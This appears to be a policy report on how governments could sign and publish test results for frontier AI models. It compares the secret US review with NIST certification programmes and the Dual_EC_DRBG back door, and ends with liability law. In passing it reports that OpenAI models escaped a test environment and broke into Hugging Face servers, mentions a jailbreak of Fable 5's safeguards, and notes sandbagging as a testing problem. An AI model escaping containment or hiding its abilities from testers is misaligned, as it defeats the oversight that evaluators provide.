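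Developers may also refuse to share models if they cannot trust the government to keep quiet, though unflattering published results have not driven Anthropic or OpenAI away from the UK institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. It also warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The government argued that it had drawn the trusted partners' names from confidential customer lists.

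Protect Democracy makes the main case against secrecy. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argued for the group that the administration has a record of using regulation to play companies off against one another. The Center for American Progress imagined the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. Both groups argued that outsiders could not find out if officials chose partners unfairly under this framework. Neither offered evidence that officials had done so.

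Secrecy can also favour established companies, because a large developer that has read the rules can plan a launch around them, while a smaller rival has to guess what they are. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

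Honest mistakes are probably more common than favouritism. Readers could notice the conflicting scores in the 2024 report on o1 because both were published. Officials running a classified benchmark could make the same kind of mistake, and a developer might be the only outsider able to question it. The developer would have little reason to do so if the mistake made its model look less dangerous.

Secrecy about the government's review also hurts independent testers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published detailed accounts. Protect Democracy pointed out in its complaint that those researchers could not know whether the government's review tests for the same kind of failure. The accounts show that experts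 can describe a serious security incident in detail soon after it happens.

The two sides disagree about less than the lawsuit suggests. The government's best arguments are for withholding the questions and the exact threshold, which Protect Democracy has not asked for. Those arguments do little to justify hiding the rules of the review, and they are compatible with a signed notice that a review took place.

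## Mandates and events that bear on the testers' independence

Readers of a signed result would usually have to take parts of it on trust, because the test questions and logs would stay secret. They would therefore want to know who pays the signer, what else the signer's government wants from the developer, and who can cut off the signer's access to new models.

### What independence requires

ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, defines inspection as examining something and determining whether it meets specific requirements, or general ones on the basis of professional judgement. The 2012 edition defines impartiality as the presence of objectivity and recognises three types of inspection body. A type A body is the most independent, because neither it nor its staff may design, make, supply, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect. A type B body is an in-house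 inspector that works only for its parent organisation. A type C body can also take outside customers if its parent keeps inspection separate from its other work.

The standard allows the inspected company to pay the fee, provided that the inspectors' own pay does not influence the results and the inspection body resists commercial pressure. Most of what an inspector learns is confidential unless the client agrees otherwise or the law requires disclosure, so an inspection body could comply fully with the standard and never publish a failure.

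Researchers who study AI testing ask for more. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, ask whether evaluators can choose what to test without a provider's approval, publish without restriction, keep testing as new models come out, and attack a model without risking their access. Combining these questions with the standard gives four criteria for a state tester:

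- The tested company does not pay it.
- It has no stake in the outcome.
- It is free to publish, including bad results.
- Nobody can withdraw its access as a penalty.

A tester that fails one of these may still report honestly. The trouble is that outsiders cannot easily tell.

### The US centre

Taxpayers fund the US centre, and there is no sign that it charges developers. But in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research", as well as staff to work alongside government evaluators. Adan and colleagues treat computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can take them back. Anthropic did not offer the computing power in return for a good result, but a tester that came to rely on it would have something to lose by publishing unfavourable results.

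The centre's mandate also gives it a stake in the test results. NIST describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and tasks it with helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI stands for "super intelligence"). Signed results that foreign buyers trusted would help with that task, but a signed result showing that a leading American model was dangerous might not. The centre also tests Chinese models, which it has an incentive to find dangerous.

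The centre also has no known guarantee that it can publish. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, and the White House's move to co-manage it puts political officials closer to its decisions about what to publish.

### The UK institute

The UK institute has a better record of publishing bad news, but the British government also wants other things from the companies the institute tests. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, on the day it renamed the institute, and another with OpenAI that July. Both are voluntary and include plans to explore using the company's AI in public services. Read literally, ISO/IEC 17020 would prevent a government that buys and uses these models from housing a type A inspector of them, which would rule out almost any state tester. But the standard allows some shared ownership and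 management where these cannot influence the result, so the degree of separation between the testers and the officials who negotiate with the companies matters. Since July 2026 the testers have been in the same department as the officials who promote AI adoption.

Access to models is the institute's weakest point. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first, although American organisations had tested it. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. By the time of the report, the institute had published a post about unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5. Anthropic did not explain its decision. An evaluator in the institute's position could reasonably wonder whether the post influenced it, although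 no public evidence shows that it did.

British officials saw a wider protectionist trend. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears that only the US government would review frontier AI. The British government replied that the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the week before.

Three weeks later, the White House asked for the hold on new models, which lasted 17 days and covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All three launched on 22 September. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed a senior US official's explanation that the developers are American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". By that account, the hold was not a punishment, but it shows that a third party can interrupt the institute's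 access even when the developer is willing to cooperate.

Legal powers might help, but the British government does not appear to have introduced its promised bill by November 2026. Lord Holmes's private member's bill, reintroduced in March 2025, proposed a separate AI Authority instead. Even a British statute might not have got the institute early access in September, because the developers would have had to weigh it against a request from their own government. The University of Surrey has advised Britain to negotiate access guarantees with other governments rather than through commercial contracts, which suits the September problem better.

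### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest evidence of how the US government uses its own testing came in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cyber work.

Three days later Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use the models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the ban also applied to cyber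 defenders in partner countries. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The UK institute may still have found narrower weaknesses, which would be consistent with the complaint in the House of Lords that it had got round the safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had approved the release.

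Officials gave several reasons for the ban:

- In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- Officials told Anthropic about a possible jailbreak. The company said that it had received only verbal evidence of this and that the letter contained no specifics.
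- A senior official said that Anthropic had not taken a request to fix problems seriously enough, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.
- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the action rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

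These reasons can all be true at once, because a jailbreak would make the models more useful to a foreign military. But no agency is known to have published a test finding that supports any of them. When a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said assessment was the US centre's job, according to S&P Global (2026). The centre is not known to have published an assessment of Fable 5 either.

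Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the matter. Anthropic says Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It says it then gave the same exploit task to other models, and all of them succeeded, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. A published government test could have confirmed or contradicted this.

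Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Lutnick referred to the bureau's evaluation of the remaining "diversion risks", but again no test was published.

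Anthropic also reported that the US centre had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This makes the ban harder to understand, since the old safeguards were in place when the government acted. The centre may have tested them only after the ban, or Anthropic may have summarised the centre's view generously. A dated statement signed by the centre would have shown which explanation was correct.

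### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it was "starting with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", whose identities it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media. The Center for American Progress, citing Axios, says the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

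The government published no test result when it asked for the limit or when it lifted it, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials found something dangerous that OpenAI then fixed or just wanted more time. OpenAI and the government probably had good reasons to keep some details private, but a statement such as "testing finished on 7 July; no further restriction requested" would have revealed little.

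### Whether a signature would become a permit

If the US centre had signed a report on Fable 5 before 9 June, the change of course would have been easier to judge. Readers could have compared the Amazon technique with what the centre had already tested, and Anthropic would have had an official document to use in a legal challenge. The report would not have prevented the ban, because the Commerce Department could still have cited new evidence or a different risk.

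The same document could also have become a permit in practice. According to S&P Global, Kessler also warned Congress that his bureau could restrict the spread of a model whose developer bypassed the process in the June executive order. A cautious developer would wait for the centre's signature before launching, whatever the order says about licences, and customers and insurers might wait for it too. The centre could then delay a product worth billions of dollars by taking longer to write its report.

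That would put more pressure on the testers. A developer with a launch date has reason to argue over wording, and an official who favours or dislikes the company has reason to hurry or delay the signature. Testers would find such pressure especially hard to resist without known criteria. Shortly before the June ban ended, the Foundation for American Innovation argued that even the administration did not know which safety standards would satisfy it. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that nobody could say what would happen if the 30-day review ran out before testers and developers agreed. It also noted that the Commerce Department had acted before the classified testing process could have started, although the order gives the department only a consultative role in developing that process.

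One way to limit the problem is to record the test results and the release decision in separate documents with separate signers. The centre would sign a report of what the model did, on a fixed schedule and whatever the result. If the Commerce Department then wanted to block the model, it would sign its own decision and give its reasons. The department would probably still rely on the centre's findings, so developers would still argue about them. But a favourable report would no longer amount to approval, and an official who overruled it would have to do so openly.

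Anthropic seems open to something like this. In its statement on the ban, it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is statutory, transparent and "grounded in technical facts". This is less of a problem in Britain for now, because the UK institute cannot block a release, so its signature would carry no such threat.

### The NSA's double role

On the classified side of the American system, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. If the director does both jobs, which the order leaves unclear, nobody outside the agency is well placed to catch a badly designed test or a misread result, and the NSA's signature would not independently confirm the result.

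The federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres as assessors between the developers and the government. These centres are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Its examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the Institute for Defense Analyses. The laboratories have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that the extra step would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the contracts already exist.

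This would deal with pressure from developers better than with pressure from the state. The Department of War, which includes the NSA, sponsors these laboratories. The NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on the federation's list. A laboratory might hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's benchmark was flawed. Choosing a laboratory with a different sponsor would help, and so would letting it publish an unclassified statement of whether it agreed with the agency.

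The administration has its own reasons for the current approach. At the September launch of the White House's AI accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). President Trump had earlier rejected a draft order with a 90-day review because he worried it would stifle innovation. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Private letters also let officials act within hours, which would be valuable if a model really were helping a foreign military.

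The best argument for giving the NSA a large role is that it knows which attacks foreign states use and which American systems are exposed, and a public body without that knowledge could not build as realistic a test. This is a good reason for the agency to design the benchmark, but it does not require the agency to check its own work. The federation's proposal would also keep the benchmark classified.

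### Other possible signers

A government could also leave the signing to someone else. The candidates differ mainly in what they know, who pays them and who controls their access.

| Possible signer | Who pays | Who controls access to the model | Classified threat knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| State institute | Taxpayers | Developer, and sometimes the US government | Yes |
| Federally funded research centre | Sponsoring US agency | Government and developer | Yes, if the agency shares it |
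| Auditor under the White House accord | Probably the audited company | The audited company | Not normally |
| Independent verification organisation | Depends on the scheme | Developer, unless a law sets the terms | Not normally |
| Foreign institute | Its own taxpayers | Developer and the developer's government | Some, through its own agencies and allies |

The safety accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they will also aim to have an independent board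 committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

The companies have until that same January date to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls. They would write these standards themselves, and an auditor hired in December could start work a month before the standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also found no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor's signature might eventually show that a company had followed its own rules, but it would not replace a government test of what a model can do.

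Letting companies choose their auditors creates another problem. Suppose five auditors are available, each has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault, and their mistakes are independent. If the company could find out in advance what each would conclude, the chance that at least one would pass the faulty model is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41.

If companies could predict auditors' results and shop around for a pass, the risk of a false pass would rise from 10% to 41%. Companies usually cannot predict auditors this well, but they can learn which ones tend to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The federation wants private auditors to do the testing under government oversight, partly because it says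 recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

Independent verification organisations would be licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping those who pay for evaluations separate from those who conduct them. Under the proposal, an arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and companies could not suppress important findings. Every evaluation would end in a public statement of its scope, result and limits. If a company withheld evidence, the organisation could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the company would not get a pass by withholding information.

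American law is moving slowly in this direction. California's new law lets organisations apply for official designation but does not require developers to use a designated organisation. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual audits from 2028 by auditors who are financially independent of them. A draft federal bill would have the US centre license most of these organisations. The government would then vouch for the auditors, who would vouch for the results, and this would keep the centre out of arguments over individual models. The bill would also let the centre, which is industry's main contact in government, decide who may audit industry.

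Private evaluators can sometimes get more access to a model than state testers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over what these evaluators may publish have already begun. They note that the field is small and that evaluators and company staff often share friends and ideas. State institutes probably have that problem too, since they recruit from the same field.

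A state tester can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers and does not need to win its next contract from the company it has just tested. The National Cyber Security Centre's help with Zero Energy illustrates the first advantage. A private auditor could obtain security clearances, but the intelligence agencies would still decide what to share. For biological and chemical weapons, governments may not want to share the most useful information with a private firm. On ordinary matters, such as whether a company followed its own safety plan, the state has no such advantage, and a well-designed private audit may be more independent.

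A foreign institute could sign alongside the domestic one. The UK institute has no duty to promote American standards, and the US centre has no stake in a British investment deal, so each would be a check on the other's conflicts of interest. The 2024 joint reports were an early version of this. The two bodies ran separate tests for those reports, but a reader could easily assume that both had confirmed every number, so a joint signature needs to specify who ran which tests.

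Adan and colleagues found a similar difficulty in three joint exercises by an international network of safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Its name on the report reflects real work but not an independent check of the scores. Each co-signer should state which tests it ran, which logs it examined and which results it accepted from a partner.

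Co-signing would be most useful when the two governments disagreed, which is also when one of them might lose access. During the September hold, the UK institute could not have signed anything about the three new models before they launched. If joint signatures had been routine, a launch with only the American signature would at least have prompted people to ask why the UK's was missing.

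## How other government testing programmes issue their results

NIST signs certificates for encryption products, publishes error rates for face recognition software under each vendor's name, and sells samples of materials with a certificate of what they contain. All three programmes are older than the AI institutes, and in each NIST puts its name to a result without recommending the product. The encryption programme certified products against a standard that probably contained a back door.

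| Programme | What is tested, and by whom | What the document claims | Correction or withdrawal | Main disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic module validation (US and Canada) | Encryption software and hardware; accredited private laboratories | The module met a published standard | Caveat, historical status or revocation | No warranty, no endorsement |
| Face recognition tests (NIST) | Algorithms; NIST | Measured error rates | Newer reports | No endorsement; not necessarily the best product |
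| Reference material certificates (NIST) | Samples of a material; NIST, often with other laboratories | A value and its uncertainty | Expiry date; NIST notifies registered buyers of changes | Void if anyone contaminates or alters the sample |
| AI Technology Evaluation (NIST) | AI models; NIST | Scores and their uncertainty | Periodic updates; no withdrawal procedure known | No endorsement |
| Commercial Product Assurance (UK) | Security products; commercial laboratories | The product met published requirements | Expiry or withdrawal | No guarantee that the product is free of flaws |

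### Cryptographic module validation

A cryptographic module is the software or hardware in a product that does the encrypting. American federal agencies must use modules that the government has validated against the FIPS 140 standards. NIST treats anything else as no protection at all, as if nobody had encrypted the data. NIST runs the programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) sets out the steps:

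1. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory and supplies the module and its documents.
2. The laboratory tests the module against published requirements, and the vendor fixes any faults.
3. The laboratory sends the government its report and pays NIST a fee. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the package includes a signed letter recommending validation.
4. Government reviewers send comments until the laboratory has answered all of them.
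5. NIST posts the certificate online. After the end of the month, the two governments sign a list of all the certificates they issued in it.

NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026) is the signed list of the 37 modules validated in January 2026. It ends with two officials' names and time stamps, apparently from digital signatures, dated 2 and 17 March. The second official signed ten weeks after the first module on the list was validated. The column for version information appears to be blank, so the signatures do not cover the detail buyers most need. Buyers have to look up the version on NIST's website, which is the official record.

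In the document, the two governments validate the laboratory's results, but give no warranty and note that nobody has tested the products' reliability. NIST's *Validated Modules* adds that the standard does not cover the supplier's reputation or ownership. NIST lets a vendor call its product "compliant" if the vendor merely believes it meets the standard, but requires an independent test and a certificate number before the vendor can call it "validated".

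The programme has a procedure for products whose identity is secret. If American arms export rules cover a module, NIST reviews it and signs the certificate alone. The public entry omits the name and vendor but keeps the certificate number, dates, security level and laboratory. In early December 2026 NIST listed 771 active certificates, and two of them, numbers 5501 and 5590, had no name or vendor, which fits this rule. Vendors can also hide a module that is still under review, but NIST includes it in the total. On 30 November, NIST had 181 modules in process, nine of which were hidden. Outsiders have no such count for government tests of AI models.

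### Waiting times and changed products

Most of the wait for a certificate has been time spent in a queue. Lawlor (2025) told a conference that a typical validation at the lowest of the four security levels took about a year, including two to four months of testing. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* records that one Amazon module spent 377 days on NIST's list, 329 of them waiting for a reviewer and 48 in review and comments.

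The queue has since become shorter. At the end of November, about a quarter fewer modules were in process than the 244 shown for 24 July in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). Of the 13 displayed modules that were waiting for a reviewer in November, nine had been waiting for five weeks or less. The other four, all SK hynix storage products, had been waiting since 2025. Review can still be slow once it starts. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) announced that SafeLogic's module had entered the queue on 19 May, and the reviewers were still dealing with comments on it six months later.

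NIST has shortened the queue partly by introducing interim validations, for which it checks less and relies more on what the laboratory reports. These last two years instead of the usual five. NIST is also trying automation, and in April 2026 it published a draft, *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Geddis, Gabiam and colleagues, 2026), on having laboratories submit their evidence in a structured form that computers can process.

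When a vendor patches a security hole, the old version keeps its validation but the patched version has none. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated 4 December 2026) strongly recommends patching anyway and sending the new version through a faster review. It also acknowledges that NIST officials have neither the information nor the authority to make that decision for an agency.

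How much retesting a change needs depends on its size. If the change does not affect security, the laboratory confirms this and runs a limited set of tests. If it does, the laboratory works out the percentage changed in each of several categories, such as security services and self-tests. Changing two services out of ten, for example, counts as 20%. The vendor can use a shorter procedure if every category stays below 30%, and otherwise needs a new full validation.

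When someone reports a flaw in a validated module, the two governments investigate with the laboratory. They can revoke the certificate, add a caveat or take no action. Nobody may cite a revoked certificate as proof of compliance. A certificate can also become "historical", a milder status that usually means the certificate is old or the rules have changed. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled every remaining certificate under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to become historical on 22 September 2026. Agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems if they accept the risk.

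The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so it can shop around for a lenient one, which is also a worry for critics of private AI audits. NIST counters this by reviewing reports and penalising laboratories for bad ones. For example, a laboratory gets five points if reviewers find a security flaw it should have caught, and at 12 points within two years, NIST's staff recommend suspending its accreditation. Its testers must also pass an exam of about a hundred questions. These checks are expensive to run, but they mean that a lenient laboratory risks suspension.

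### Results without a pass mark

In NIST's face recognition tests, developers submit algorithms and NIST runs them on images the developers have not seen. A search can miss a person who is in the database, or it can return someone who is not the person in the photo. Raising the matching threshold makes false matches rarer but misses more common. For investigations, NIST sets the threshold to zero, so the software always returns a list of candidates for a human to examine.

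In its *Face Technology Evaluations*, NIST reports error rates by vendor and sets no pass mark. This suits a technology with several uses, since a border agency and a detective may reasonably prefer different algorithms. NIST also publishes some findings that are unflattering to the industry, including in a 2019 report on how the accuracy of nearly 200 algorithms varied between demographic groups.

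NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) includes a disclaimer that naming a product does not imply that it is recommended or "necessarily the best available". NIST's regulations on calibrations and tests go further. They limit each result to the particular item tested, at the time of the test, and bar customers from using it to suggest that NIST endorses the product or guarantees its later performance.

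Vendors still advertise their results. ROC (2025) announced that its NIST results "demonstrate more than technical superiority" and confirmed its role as a "strategic provider". Cognitec's *Independent Vendor Tests* advertises a top place on a NIST leaderboard alongside the official no-endorsement disclaimer. These advertisements may not break any rule, but they suggest that a disclaimer does little to stop vendors from using government results as a sales pitch. In a separate generative AI programme, NIST bars participants from using rankings in advertisements but lets them state their own results. A government that signed AI test results could copy that rule, though it would be hard to enforce against journalists or investors.

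Reference materials are the purest example of a signed measurement. NIST sells samples, from metal alloys to peanut butter, that laboratories use to check their instruments. Each comes with a certificate giving a value such as 10.0 ± 0.4 milligrams per kilogram. The second number is an expanded uncertainty,

*U* = *k* × *u*,

where *u* is the combined standard uncertainty from all the sources of error that NIST has identified, and *k* is usually about 2, for roughly 95% confidence. The certificate also gives the smallest amount to test, storage instructions and an expiry date.

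An AI test report could have nearly the same layout as a NIST certificate, and copies of a model's weights are more alike than two jars of NIST's peanut butter. But the uncertainty is much harder to calculate, because it would have to allow for poor prompting and sandbagging as well as chance. If a tester signed "60% ± 8%" and had calculated the margin from the test runs alone, readers used to NIST's certificates would take it for a much stronger claim than it is.

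### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST (2026) announced a programme in July that tests AI models on data the developers cannot see. A different part of NIST from the US centre runs it, and participation is voluntary. The first three tasks involve interpreting images:

- measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons (641 trials);
- pictures of human genome data (10,000 trials);
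- scenes of possible public safety emergencies (3,000 trials).

In its road map for the programme, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard showing each eligible model's name and its scores with their uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* adds that the website will identify the organisation that submitted each model, but at launch the overview listed only a placeholder, "Example Model 1". NIST does not promise a model digest or a signature in any of these documents.

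NIST warns readers in its *FAQs* not to expect similar performance on new data and repeats that its reports are not endorsements. The tasks measure usefulness in science and public safety rather than dangerous abilities, so developers have less reason to object to publication. The programme is still a convenient place to try signed results, because NIST runs the models itself and could compute a digest of any model whose files it receives.

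### A British scheme that shrank

Britain's nearest equivalent to module validation was Commercial Product Assurance. GCHQ's information security arm started the scheme, and the National Cyber Security Centre took it over in 2016. Commercial laboratories checked products such as firewalls and disk encryption against published security requirements, and the centre issued the certificates.

The centre later closed the scheme to most new products but kept it for smart meters, which needed a certificate under energy industry rules. It had concluded that testing one version of a product against a fixed checklist gave weak evidence about technology that changes quickly. It now prefers what it calls principles-based assurance, which also looks at how a developer designs, builds and maintains a product. A checklist suits smart meters because each one does the same job for years and millions of homes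 have near-identical units. Copies of a frontier AI model are also identical, but the model has many uses and changes often.

### The Dual_EC_DRBG case

Encryption depends on secret numbers that nobody can guess, and a random number generator produces them. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was slow and slightly biased, but the NSA had promoted it.

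The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number *s* means adding it to itself *s* times. This is easy to do and, for large numbers, practically impossible to reverse. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state, and repeats two steps:

1. It computes *sQ* and outputs most of that point's *x*-coordinate.
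2. It computes *sP* and uses that point's *x*-coordinate as the next state.

Now suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From the output they can recover the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

This gives them the next state, and with it all the later "random" numbers. The generator drops 16 bits of each coordinate, which leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. Whoever chose the points could have chosen them so as to know *d*, and nobody else could tell by inspecting the points.

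Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, both then at Microsoft, presented this attack at a conference in 2007 and showed that about 32 bytes of output were enough. They did not accuse anyone of planting a back door. The standard let users generate their own points, but NIST's validation programme required vendors seeking FIPS 140 validation to use the published ones, which outsiders had reason to distrust.

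NIST left the generator in the standard for six more years. In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. The *Times* linked this work to Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed it from the draft of a revised standard. Reuters meanwhile reported that the security company RSA had made the generator the default in a widely used product under a $10 million NSA contract. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its product.

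NIST later released emails from 2004 that were also damaging. A NIST scientist had asked where *Q* came from, and one of the drafters replied that it was in essence the public half of a random key pair, and that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating it more openly. Nobody has published *d*, so the back door remains unproved, but whoever picks the points can exploit the design. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that someone had replaced the firewalls' *Q* with another point, which could have let whoever did it read encrypted traffic.

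After the affair, NIST lost the trust of people who had used its standards by default. The communications company Silent Circle announced in 2013 that it would move away from NIST-approved ciphers, including some that nobody had shown to be weak. Delegates to the International Organization for Standardization also cited Dual_EC_DRBG when they resisted two ciphers designed by the NSA, which the organisation dropped in 2018.

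In 2014, a panel of outside experts reviewed NIST's process and recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. In 2016, NIST adopted a formal process with public comment and fuller records of who contributed what. It still consults the NSA, as the law requires.

A module that used Dual_EC_DRBG as written could have passed an honest test, and its certificate would have been accurate. A signature would not have helped, because the fault was in the standard. Outsiders found the problem only because NIST had published the algorithm and both points. They could not check the secret benchmark and threshold that the NSA controls under Executive Order 14409 in this way. But publication alone was not enough, because NIST had the 2007 warning and did not act until the leaks.

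### What would work for AI models

An AI institute could easily adopt NIST's public status list, marking each signed result as current, historical or revoked so that readers would know whether a result was old or wrong. It could also publish the number of secret tests it runs without naming the models. As NIST advises on patches, it could tell developers to fix a dangerous weakness at once, even if the signed result then describes an older version. Otherwise a developer might delay a safety fix to keep a favourable result current.

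The 30% rule would not work for AI models, because it depends on a list of parts that a laboratory can count. A small amount of extra training can slightly alter nearly all of a model's weights and leave its behaviour almost the same, or it can remove the refusals that made the model safe. Only new tests can show which has happened. An institute could rerun a short set of tests on every new version, and repeat the full set if the scores moved by more than a stated amount.

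Module validation would be far too slow for AI. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after the one for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, it would release five more models in the 377 days that Amazon's module took to get a certificate. An AI institute would do better to sign its own results soon after testing, without a second agency's review, and correct them later if necessary. It would probably have to make more corrections than NIST usually does, so the status list would be essential.

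The lack of an agreed pass mark is the hardest difference to overcome. "Validated" is meaningful because anyone can read in FIPS 140-3 what a module had to do. For AI, the existing thresholds are mostly the developers' own or, in the American case, classified. Until there is a public pass mark, the face recognition reports are a better model than the module certificates, since NIST can publish an error rate without deciding how many errors are too many.

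## Court decisions on government liability for tests and certificates

If a government signs a mistaken test result, it may have to pay for the damage. No court appears to have decided such a case about an AI model, but American and British courts have ruled on government liability for certifying aircraft, licensing vaccines, valuing houses and inspecting cattle.

A government tester could cause loss in four ways:

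- It signs a result that is too favourable, and someone relies on it.
- It signs a result that is too harsh, and the developer loses sales.
- It leaks a developer's confidential information.
- The test itself harms an outsider.

### The Federal Tort Claims Act

People can sue the US government for damages only with its consent, which Congress gave for many negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. Under the Act, the government is liable for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable under the relevant state's law. Democracy Forward's *Responding to the Government's Common Arguments in FTCA Litigation* (2025), a guide for claimants' lawyers, explains that the private case need only be comparable. Private organizations also test products, and in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969) a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of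 *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

Congress also kept immunity for the claims now listed in the U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions*. A claim fails if any of these exceptions covers it, however careless the staff were.

| Exception | Claims it bars | When an AI tester might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary function | Claims about policy choices, even bad ones | Someone complains that it tested too little |
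| Misrepresentation | Claims arising out of false information | A signed result is wrong |
| Libel and slander | Claims arising out of damage to reputation | A result is too harsh |
| Interference with contract rights | Claims arising out of lost or disrupted contracts | A customer cancels after a bad result |
| Foreign country | Claims arising abroad | A test damages a computer outside the US |

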